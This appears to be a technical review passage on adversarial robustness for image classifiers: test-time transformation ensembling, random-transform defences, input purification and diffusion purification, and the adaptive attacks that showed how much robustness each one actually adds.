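Without an attacker, τ is zero and the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose there are two features with means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier weights them 1 and 20 because the second feature has little noise. It is about 99% accurate on unaltered examples, but an attacker with a budget of 0.54 can reverse the second feature and reduce accuracy to below 1%. For that budget, τ is 1 and the robust weights are 0.5 and 0.198. The robust classifier is only 86% accurate on unaltered examples but keeps 69% accuracy under attack.

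Kumano's theorem states that a single set of transformer weights can approach this best possible robust error on every task, with an excess error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It makes three assumptions:

- The mean μ is nonzero, and Σ is positive definite, so there is some noise in every direction.
- The attacker's budget is smaller than the length of μ. A larger budget could cancel the difference between the classes completely.
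- The transformer has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ whose eigenspaces contain part of μ. In the two-feature example, r is 2.

The results about training also require the loss to be smooth, strictly decreasing and strictly convex, with bounded derivatives, like the logistic loss. Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining finds optimal weights, while standard pretraining fails to find them even with unlimited tasks and examples. Robust prediction also needs more labelled examples than ordinary prediction to get equally close to its own optimum.

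The result gives a reason adversarial pretraining could transfer, which is that the network can learn once which kinds of feature an attacker can exploit and then find those features in each new task. Hua and colleagues observed a limited version of this when they trained only the final layer of a robust network on unaltered images and some robustness remained. But the theorem concerns tasks that differ only by a rotation, and moving from ImageNet to aircraft models changes the classes and the useful features in ways a rotation can't describe. It also concerns transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax step of ordinary transformers.

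## Averaging predictions over transformed copies of the input

A test-time transformation changes only the input image, whereas pretraining, extra images and fine-tuning all change the classifier's weights. A simple version is to classify several slightly altered copies of the image and average the predictions. Developers have long used this to gain a little accuracy on ordinary images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) found that this averaging also raised the robust accuracy of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by about two percentage points on average.

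Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) averages predictions over the same flips and crops for every image. Papers proposing earlier defences, which used random transformations, claimed much larger gains, but these mostly disappeared under better attacks.

### The procedure

TTE works as follows:

1. Choose a set of horizontal flips, crops and flipped crops. To crop a CIFAR-10 image, pad it with four blank pixels on each side and cut out a window of the original size. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. Pérez and colleagues drew the crop positions at random once and then kept them fixed.
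2. For each test image, make the transformed copies and keep the original as one of the set.
3. Run every copy through the classifier, which takes one forward pass per copy.
4. Average each class's scores over the copies and predict the class with the highest average.

If f is the underlying model and t₁ to t_K are the transformations, with t₁ leaving the image unchanged, the complete classifier is

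$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(t_k(x)\big)$$

In this example with invented scores, an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat, and the classifier processes three copies of it. Each cell gives the cat score, then the dog score.

| Copy | Attack on the underlying model | Attack on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Flipped | 2.6 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.7 |
| Shifted | 1.9 / 1.7 | 1.4 / 1.8 |
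| Average | 1.9 / 1.6 | 1.5 / 1.8 |

The first attack fools the underlying model, but its perturbation works less well once the picture is flipped or shifted, so the averaged prediction is still cat. An attacker who knows about the copies can look for a perturbation that works on all of them. In the last column, such a perturbation reduces the dog's lead on the original copy from 0.8 to 0.4 but changes the averaged prediction to dog. TTE improves robustness only on images where no permitted perturbation can change the averaged prediction to a wrong class.

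### Attacking the complete defence

Flips and crops only move pixels around, so their gradients are exact and easy to compute. The attacker computes the gradient for each copy, moves each value back to the pixel it came from, and averages. Suppose the attacker wants to increase the dog score minus the cat score, and the gradient of this loss for one pixel is +3 through the original, −4 through the flipped copy and −2 through the shifted copy. The average is −1, so the attacker should lower the pixel value, whereas someone attacking the underlying model alone would use only the +3 and raise it.

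The transformations are differentiable and never change, so the attacker needs neither BPDA nor EOT, and AutoAttack can treat the whole ensemble as one larger fixed network. Pérez and colleagues chose flips and crops for this reason and ran AutoAttack on the complete classifier.

A further check for masked gradients used a small TRADES network with ten copies per image. Under targeted APGD at 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 51.54% after 10 steps, 51.41% after 50 and 51.40% after 100, so the attack had levelled off. The underlying network's accuracy ended at 48.69%. At a budget of 64/255, both accuracies fell to nearly zero, as expected if gradients are not masked.

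### Gains on adversarially trained models

Pérez and colleagues downloaded seven trained CIFAR-10 models and added TTE without retraining them. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Underlying model | Without TTE (%) | With TTE (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATES (adversarial training with early stopping) | 51.46 | 54.17 | 2.71 |
| TRADES | 53.11 | 55.49 | 2.38 |
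| Pretrained on ImageNet | 54.92 | 56.43 | 1.51 |
| MART (misclassification-aware training) | 56.75 | 58.94 | 2.19 |
| HYDRA (pruned network) | 57.64 | 60.38 | 2.74 |
| AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) | 60.53 | 61.99 | 1.46 |
| Gowal and colleagues' 2020 network | 63.29 | 64.55 | 1.26 |

Robustness improved by 2.04 points on average. Clean accuracy hardly changed (between −0.18 and +0.29 points), so the improvement avoided the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

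The ImageNet-pretrained model from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika gives direct evidence on combining pretraining with a test-time addition. It gained from TTE, but less than ATES or TRADES did. Its gain may be even smaller than the table shows, because the paper's supplement gives its accuracy without TTE as 55.31%, which would make the gain 1.12 points. This higher baseline is more plausible because targeted APGD alone left the model at 55.32%, and for each of the other six models, the AutoAttack result is within 0.05 points of the targeted APGD result.

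TRADES with TTE, at 55.49%, was about as robust as the pretrained model without TTE. The models also differ in their training methods, so this doesn't show that TTE and pretraining are interchangeable. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether pretraining caused the smaller gain from TTE. The most robust model gained least, but HYDRA started fairly high and gained most, so baseline robustness doesn't fully explain the differences in gain either.

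On CIFAR-100, ATES rose 1.83 points, from 24.96% to 26.79%, and AWP rose 0.86. The paper lists a gain of 1.19 for the ImageNet-pretrained model, but the accuracies beside it, 28.61% and 29.50%, differ by 0.89. Correcting this lowers the average gain from the stated 1.29 points to 1.19. The supplement again gives a higher baseline for the pretrained model, 28.96%, which would lower its gain to 0.54.

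The ImageNet test used Feature Denoising, an adversarially trained network with extra layers that remove noise from its features. At the large budget of 16/255, TTE raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.23% to 6.44%, a relative gain of about 50%. The attack still succeeded on most of the images the network normally classifies correctly.

TTE does not replace adversarial training. It raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 16.18% to 29.81%, a much larger gain than any adversarially trained model had. But Pérez and colleagues tested this network at a budget of only 2/255, because ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255.

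### Gains by attack

The gain on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on the attack. The table below shows gains in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, for ATES, for the average of all seven CIFAR-10 models, and for Feature Denoising on ImageNet.

| Attack | ATES | Seven-model average | Feature Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2.98 | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| APGD, targeted | 2.69 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
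| FAB | 2.79 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| Square Attack | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2.58 |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, almost never fooled the ensemble on CIFAR-10 images where the gradient attacks failed. For ATES with TTE, targeted APGD alone left 54.19% accuracy, and all four attacks together left 54.17%. If averaging were interfering with the gradient attacks and the true gain were closer to 0.7 points, Square Attack should have succeeded on more of the images that those attacks missed. Square Attack alone left 60.67% accuracy, so it was much weaker than targeted APGD even against the complete defence.

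The attacks also produce different perturbations. Gradient attacks adjust each pixel precisely, and they may lose more of their effect when the same perturbation is applied to shifted and mirrored copies. Square Attack changes whole square patches, which might survive a small shift better. Neither explanation accounts for ImageNet, where the gain was largest against Square Attack. Pérez and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these explanations.

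Certified results are useful here because they don't depend on the strength of any attack. Pérez and colleagues added TTE to two networks that use randomised smoothing and measured the average certified radius, which is the size of the ℓ2 perturbation that each test image provably withstands, averaged over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. At the highest noise level tested, TTE increased the average radius by about 10% for ordinary smoothing and by about 7% for SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training. These increases can't be converted into points of robust accuracy at 8/255, but they make it less likely that the whole benefit of TTE comes from attacks failing.

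### Choosing the copies, and the cost

Pérez and colleagues tried 13 sets of transformations on each model. Their headline results use the best set for each model, scored on the same tests they used to choose it. Picking the best of 13 noisy results tends to overstate the gain. The supplement lists every set, so we can check how much this matters by using one set for all seven models.

| Copies in addition to the original | Forward passes | Average gain (points) | Smallest and largest gain |
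|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | 2 | 1.37 | 0.35 to 2.17 |
| One crop | 2 | 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.89 |
| Four crops | 5 | 0.32 | −0.25 to 0.85 |
| One flip, one crop | 3 | 1.62 | 1.09 to 2.37 |
| One flip, one crop, one flipped crop | 4 | 1.78 | 1.12 to 2.64 |
| One flip, three crops, three flipped crops | 8 | 1.98 | 1.19 to 2.74 |
| One flip, four crops, four flipped crops | 10 | 1.85 | 1.03 to 2.71 |

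When every model uses the eight-copy set, the average gain is 1.98 points, compared with the reported 2.04, so choosing a set separately for each model inflated the result very little. The eight-copy set was itself selected afterwards as the best single set, but the neighbouring sets score almost as well.

The flip alone gives about 70% of the eight-copy gain with only one extra forward pass. Crops without a flip add little robustness and sometimes reduce it. The paper's claim that all the transformations improved robustness holds for the TRADES and ImageNet results in its main text, but the supplement shows small losses for some crop-only sets on three of the other CIFAR-10 models.

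Pérez and colleagues tried all 81 possible crop positions with a small TRADES network. With the crop alone, small shifts worked best. When they averaged the predictions for the crop and the original image, larger shifts towards the corners worked better, except for the corners themselves. A copy that is nearly identical to the original probably adds little because the same perturbation fools the network on both.

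Each copy requires a full forward pass, so the eight-copy set takes about eight times the computation of a single prediction. Running the copies as one batch can reduce the delay but not the computation. TTE needs no training, so it suits someone with a finished model and few images to classify. A developer classifying millions of images would probably use only the flip. Pérez and colleagues didn't compare TTE with a larger network that takes the same computation per prediction. That comparison would be a fairer test of whether eight passes are worth a gain of two points.

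### Transformations the model has not seen in training

All seven models had trained on flipped and cropped images. When Pérez and colleagues used transformations that were missing from training, the results were mostly worse:

- Blurring with a Gaussian filter lowered the robust accuracy of the published TRADES model by 2.90 to 7.40 points, depending on the filter. One might have expected blurring to remove some of the perturbation.
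- A TRADES model trained without crops had 48.64% robust accuracy. Adding between one and four crops at test time lowered this to between 41.39% and 47.04%.
- A TRADES model trained without flips had 46.29% robust accuracy, and adding a flip at test time raised it to 50.19%.

TTE seems to help only when the transformed copies look like images the classifier already handles well. Pérez and colleagues conclude that it helps if and only if the training and test transformations match, but their flip result contradicts this. A mirrored photograph still looks like an ordinary photograph, so a classifier can often handle it without special training, while blank borders and blurring are less familiar.

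Averaging predictions over common transformations can lower accuracy on some kinds of image, even without an attacker. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) tested this on medical images. On a blood-cell dataset, flips, mild rotations and small colour changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points for models that had started above 95%, and using more copies lowered it further. The paper attributes the losses to a mismatch between the altered images and the batch-normalisation statistics that the network learned in training. Developers should therefore check clean accuracy before using TTE on a new kind of image.

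No independent group appears to have repeated the robustness tests on adversarially trained classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The strongest CIFAR-10 model that Pérez and colleagues used had about 63% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% in 2024. Stronger models mostly gained less, so a current model might gain around one point, but this is a guess. More recent work has applied flips and crops to CLIP, and *ATAC* (2025) includes them among its baselines there.

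### Random transformations

An older idea is to draw new transformations for every prediction, so that the attacker can't know which ones the classifier will apply. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence of this kind, BaRT, which draws from 25 transformations, including noise, colour changes and zooming, and applies up to ten of them in random order.

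NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the main ImageNet results. With ten transformations, a ResNet-50 had 36% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained Inception v3. The claimed 24-fold improvement therefore compares different architectures, and the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, with almost no robustness and the same clean accuracy as its ordinary counterpart. BaRT also lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76% to 65%.

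The BaRT team attacked the complete defence using EOT with up to 40 draws, and BPDA with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that these imitations were the weak point. They rebuilt BaRT because its official code and weights weren't public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks all used 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a budget of 16/255 and differed only in how they computed gradients.

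| Gradient used for the transformations | All transformations (%) | Differentiable ones only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Treat each transformation as doing nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1 |

The imitation networks did worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping a 224-pixel image can move pixels much further. Errors also build up when the attacker passes a gradient through several imitations in a row. Using exact gradients cut the accuracy that remained under BPDA by roughly half or more. This suggests that the original 36% for BaRT on ImageNet was much too high, but it doesn't give a corrected figure, since Imagenette has only ten classes.

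### A stronger attack on random defences

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best random defence they could. They used 33 differentiable types of transformation, tuned their strength and frequency automatically, and averaged the predictions over many random draws. The defence was 89.0% accurate on unaltered Imagenette images. A standard EOT attack reduced accuracy to 70.8%, which would have looked like excellent robustness achieved without adversarial training.

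A better attack left 6.3%. It used exact gradients too, but differed from standard EOT in three ways:

- It averages the class scores over the random draws first and then computes the loss. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages those. The new loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, and its gradient varies less from draw to draw.
- It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which carry features past a block of layers unchanged. These gradients agree better between draws.
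- It combines each step with several running averages of earlier steps, so that random errors partly cancel out.

All three parts of the attack mattered. The attack left 51% accuracy when it used only the first two, and 23% when it used only the running averages. The full attack also needed more than a thousand steps to level off.

AutoAttack combined with EOT barely worked, leaving accuracy at 85.5%. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. That is enough against a fixed network, but a random defence may classify the same image correctly the next time it runs. TTE doesn't have this problem because it uses the same copies every time.

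Random defences can still look strong against an attacker who doesn't account for the transformations. SAFER, the method introduced in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026), is an example. It averages predictions over the original image and four randomly transformed copies, giving more weight to copies whose features agree. Koziak and Guo added it to classifiers that keep updating themselves on the test images, with no adversarial training. On a dataset of paintings, SAFER raised one such classifier's accuracy from 5.0% to 73.1% under PGD perturbations computed on another model. Its accuracy with SAFER was 73.3% when the transferred perturbations came from AutoAttack. An EOT attack on the complete defence reduced accuracy to between 13% and 18% with one random draw per step, and to about 6% or 7% with eight. Replacing the weighted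 average with a plain one made little difference. SAFER may be useful against someone limited to transfer attacks, but it adds little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

### Random transformations with adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained their random defence adversarially, using 50 steps of their own attack in the inner loop. The table compares the result with ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. The attack budget is 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

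| Defence | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations only | 89.0 / 6.3 | 81.1 / 29.9 |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8 / 8.7 | 80.7 / 41.3 |
| Adversarial training only | 78.3 / 37.1 | 81.9 / 45.3 |
| TRADES only | 87.4 / 33.2 | 81.3 / 46.9 |

Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its robust accuracy by 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Imagenette. But the combination was still less robust than adversarial training alone, by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.4 on Imagenette.

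The likely cause is a weak inner attack, which ran for 50 steps but needs over a thousand. A thousand-step inner attack might give a better result, but it was impractical for Sitawarin and colleagues to try. They also didn't test adding random transformations to a network that had already been adversarially trained. The blurring result from Pérez and colleagues suggests that such a network would lose robustness unless its training had included similar transformations.

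## Cleaning the input before classifying it

Purification methods change an image to undo an attacker's perturbation, then pass the result to the classifier. Some run an optimisation on each test image, much like an attack in reverse. Others redraw the image with a generative model, usually a diffusion model.

The papers that introduced these methods reported much higher robust accuracy than the underlying models had. When other researchers attacked the complete defences on CIFAR-10, they found essentially no gain over adversarially trained models. Purification can make an ordinary network more robust, but adversarial training adds much more robustness.

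### Corrections found by optimisation

Four methods from 2021 and 2022 add a small correction r to the input x and classify x + r with the underlying model f. Each uses a different objective to choose r.

Hedge defense, by Wu and colleagues, increases the sum of the classification losses over all K classes:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le 8/255}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(x+r),\, k\big)$$

This sum is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so increasing it moves the image towards a more confident prediction. With three classes, the sum is 3.30 when the probabilities are equal and 4.83 when they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Wu and colleagues reasoned that misclassified images have steeper gradients than correctly classified ones. Twenty PGD steps should therefore change many wrong predictions but few correct ones.

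Alfarra and colleagues' anti-adversaries start from the model's own prediction ŷ and take two gradient steps to make the model more confident in it:

$$\min_{r}\; L\big(f(x+r),\, \hat{y}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

Attacks usually work by lowering the model's confidence, and the correction is meant to cancel that out.

Mao and colleagues' contrastive reversal assumes that an attack also disrupts the similarity between different views of the same image. The method makes two or four random views of the image and computes a contrastive loss from the classifier's intermediate features, using other images for comparison, then takes 40 PGD steps on r to lower that loss.

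AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, uses a second network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. At test time, it adjusts the image with ten PGD steps to lower the network's predicted probability that the image has been attacked.

Croce and colleagues tested all four on adversarially trained models, using attacks designed against the complete defence. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and prediction time relative to the underlying model.

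| Defence | Claimed (%) | Under Croce and colleagues' attacks (%) | Underlying model (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |

None of the four improved on its underlying model. SODEF, a defence that adds a differential-equation layer to the network, also ended up slightly below its underlying model. Some of the losses are small. Hedge defense's two-point loss corresponds to 20 of 1,000 test images, and it changed the results of two other models by 0.0 and +0.2 points, so it probably has no effect on robustness.

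Most of the claimed gains were measured using transfer attacks computed on the underlying model. The next table compares them with the gains measured under attacks on the complete defence.

| Defence | Underlying model or dataset | Underlying accuracy (%) | Transfer attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defense | Gowal and colleagues' 2020 network | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
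| Hedge defense | Carmon and colleagues' network | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| Hedge defense | Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |
| Contrastive reversal | CIFAR-10 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| AID-purifier | CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| AID-purifier | SVHN, budget 12/255 | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robustness appeared to improve by 2.9 to 9.1 points under the transfer attacks, but almost all of that gain disappeared under the adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks used BPDA to approximate the gradient through the correction, and added EOT for the two randomized methods.

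AutoAttack is especially misleading as a transfer attack. By default, it returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking, so most of the images it returns for a robust model are unaltered. Contrastive reversal kept 67.0% accuracy against perturbations from AutoAttack and 63.9% against those from an APGD attack that always returned its strongest perturbation.

The exception is SVHN, where AID-purifier still added 18.6 points under the adaptive attack. But the underlying model had only 10.5% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy, so better training would have helped more than AID-purifier did.

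### Why anti-adversaries can't move the decision boundary

Anti-adversaries only strengthen the prediction the model has already made. Suppose a classifier reduces each image to one number and predicts cat above zero and dog below it. An attacker moves a cat picture from 0.3 to −0.1, so the classifier predicts dog. The anti-adversary then moves the picture further in the same direction, perhaps to −0.6, and the prediction is still dog. If the attacker could move the picture only to 0.1, the anti-adversary would move it to 0.6 and the prediction would still be cat. Apart from rare numerical errors, a perturbation therefore fools the complete defence exactly when it fools the underlying model.

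The apparent gain comes from the change in confidence, which flattens the cross-entropy loss and leaves PGD little gradient to follow. Square Attack is also weakened, because it relies on small changes in the output scores. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, which needs only the predicted class, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the defence. Perturbations computed on the underlying model with APGD lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

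### Corrections on models without robust training

The other four defences Croce and colleagues tested were built on models with little or no robustness. Two clean the input by optimisation and one by denoising. The fourth, closed-loop control, adjusts the network's intermediate activations instead. All budgets are 8/255 except for closed-loop control, which has a budget of 2/255.

| Defence | Claimed (%) | Under Croce and colleagues' attacks (%) | Underlying model (%) |
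|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Shi and colleagues' self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Qian and colleagues' one-step correction | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| ADP (denoising with a score model) | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

These defences added some robustness, but only ADP added much. Even ADP's 33.7% is well below what adversarial training alone achieves at the same budget, and ADP takes 176 times as long per prediction as the underlying model.

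Shi and colleagues' method shows how much the choice of gradient can matter. It corrects the image by making the classifier's outputs on two augmented copies agree. To attack it, Croce and colleagues averaged the classification gradient over all the intermediate images from the correction, instead of using only the last one. This pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong class. In the original evaluation, single-step FGSM was often a stronger attack than PGD, which was a warning sign.

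### TETRA

The gradients of adversarially trained classifiers have a property that an ordinary network's gradients lack. They tend to resemble visible features of the target class. If one changes a photograph of a parrot to raise the score for toucan, toucan-like features start to appear on its wing. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, used this property in a defence called TETRA:

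1. For each class k, take 30 gradient steps to find a change r that makes the image look more like class k without altering it much. The objective is

$$\min_{r}\; L\big(f(x+r),\, k\big) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|r\|_2^2$$

2. Measure the size of each change, ‖r‖₂.
3. Predict the class that needed the smallest change.

TETRA changes the image toward each class and predicts the class that needs the smallest change. If an attacked cat picture needs a change of size 0.3 to look more like a cat, 0.4 for a horse and 0.9 for a dog, TETRA predicts cat even if the classifier scores horse highest. Unlike anti-adversaries, TETRA can therefore overturn the classifier's prediction. On an ordinary network, it reached only about 1% accuracy under attack, which fits the claim that it needs a robust model's gradients.

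Blau and colleagues reported that TETRA raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points at 8/255. The robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' 2020 network rose from 65.88% to 72.02%, while its clean accuracy fell from 91.09% to 88.18%. The gains were larger against attacks the models had not seen in training. The same network's accuracy rose from 27.21% to 49.21% against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.0. TETRA took 23 to 127 times as long per prediction as the underlying model on CIFAR-10.

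All of these figures come from computing AutoAttack perturbations on the underlying model and applying TETRA afterwards. Tests of this kind showed gains of similar size for hedge defense, contrastive reversal and AID-purifier, but adaptive attacks then removed those gains. If Blau and colleagues used AutoAttack's default settings, it would also have left most of the images unaltered.

AutoAttack stops at the first mistake, so many attacked images end up barely inside the wrong class, where they are probably easiest for TETRA to correct. An attacker who knew about TETRA would look for a perturbation that makes the wrong class the one that requires the smallest change, and could follow gradients through the 30 steps to find it.

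Blau and colleagues designed one special attack, but it tests only the shortcut in FETRA, their version for datasets with many classes. FETRA compares only the classes that the underlying model scores highest, 20 of them on ImageNet. The attack tries to push the correct class out of that group but doesn't target the comparison of distances. With 20 classes, it lowered the share of images whose correct class remained in the group by 2.5 percentage points. The reported gains are therefore evidence of protection against transferred perturbations and can't be compared with gains measured under adaptive attacks.

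### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification replaces the per-image optimisation with a generative model trained on ordinary images. The best-known version is DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Mix the input with random Gaussian noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in small steps until a clean-looking image remains.
3. Classify that image with the underlying model.

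The first step computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising time t* grows. Too little noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the picture. Purifiers typically use 10% to 15% of the full noising process.

This method should add robustness because the noise drowns out the perturbation and the diffusion model then produces a natural image. On a common noise schedule with 1,000 steps, α is about 0.90 after 100 steps. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale and shrinks to 0.059, so the noise's standard deviation is more than five times as large.

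That comparison is too optimistic, because an attacker's changes add up over many pixels while random noise mostly cancels out, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. For a linear unit with 3,072 equally weighted inputs, this perturbation can shift the output about ten times as far as the noise typically does. Much of the protection must therefore come from the denoiser, which is a neural network that an attacker can also try to exploit.

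### Better gradients for DiffPure

Attacking the complete defence requires passing gradients back through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: the gradients can vanish or explode, storing the intermediate results takes too much memory, and the random noise changes every time. Early evaluations avoided these problems by using BPDA to skip the whole purifier when computing gradients. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient with a numerical solver, but solver errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

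In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly through the purifier. When the full process didn't fit in memory, they used a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. They combined these gradients with PGD, using 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 purifier runs per gradient, each with fresh noise. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with underlying models that had no adversarial training.

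| Purifier | BPDA (%) | Gradients through the purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP (diffusion guided by the input image) | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO (a trained, non-diffusion purifier) | 47.18 | 0.00 |

ADP's result is almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found independently. Using full gradients and many draws, *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure, which is very close to Lee and Kim's figure.

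DiffPure's measured accuracy depended as much on the choice of attack as on the quality of the gradients. It was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients. With Lee and Kim's gradients, it was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT.

Weak attacks can also lead developers to choose the wrong design. GDMP guides the denoising so that the output stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, this guidance barely changed robust accuracy, which was about 75% without it and between 74% and 76% with either of two kinds. Under the stronger attack, accuracy was 38.44% with no guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on squared pixel differences, and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. Guidance seems to have preserved the attacker's perturbation along with the rest of the image.

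Lee and Kim then designed a purifier that cleans each image eight times, with increasing noise. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure with the same classifier, but an adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, the new purifier reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. That three-point lead is uncertain because the ImageNet attack took only 20 steps.

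### Trying the same image again

Diffusion purification can also give different results from one run to the next, so an attacker who needs only one success, for example to get past a login check, can submit the same image repeatedly.

If each independent try has probability p of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each try independently has a probability p = 0.1 of causing a misclassification, the chance of at least one in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Testing each image only once doesn't show how many images would withstand repeated tries. A single-try accuracy of 90% could mean that every image fails one time in ten, in which case only about 35% are classified correctly on all ten tries, or that a tenth of the images always fail and the rest never do, in which case 90% are.

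*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that many images lie between these extremes. In its test of DiffPure at 8/255, 46.3% of images failed on some draws but not on others. Testing each image once overestimated robustness to ten tries by 17.9 percentage points.

Some of these errors happen without an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues measured 90.98% average accuracy for DiffPure on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly on every draw. Low accuracy over repeated tries therefore includes both errors caused by the perturbation and errors the purifier makes without it. An attacker benefits from both, but only the errors caused by the perturbation show how well the attack works.

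DiffHammer also changes how EOT combines gradients, because a plain average can fail when different draws have different weaknesses. Suppose raising a pixel value helps the attacker on six draws, each with a gradient of +1, and hurts on four, each with a gradient of −3. The average is −0.6, so EOT lowers the pixel value, which helps on only four draws. DiffHammer estimates which draws a single perturbation could fool together and gives them more weight. It also combines their gradients before passing them back through the purifier, so it needs only one slow backward pass. At 4/255, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with EOT.

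### Exact gradients and majority voting

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors even in attacks described as using full gradients. Because of rounding, some programs used slightly different time steps to compute the output and the gradient. Others left out the part of the gradient that passes through GDMP's guidance. Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and ran more random draws in parallel to make the average gradient less noisy.

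They also argue that such attacks make the purifier generate adversarial images. Their theorem shows that an attack with correct gradients optimises the entire denoising process together with the classifier. The theorem doesn't predict how far accuracy will fall, so the case against purification depends on the experiments.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, using 256 test images and a classifier without adversarial training. The "any error" column counts an image as robust only if the attack never found an error in the ten draws checked at each step. The last column uses a majority vote over ten draws, which Kassis and colleagues propose as a better way to use a random purifier.

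| Purifier | Attack | Any error counts (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer, exact gradients | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| GDMP | DiffHammer, exact gradients | 7.81 | 25.39 |

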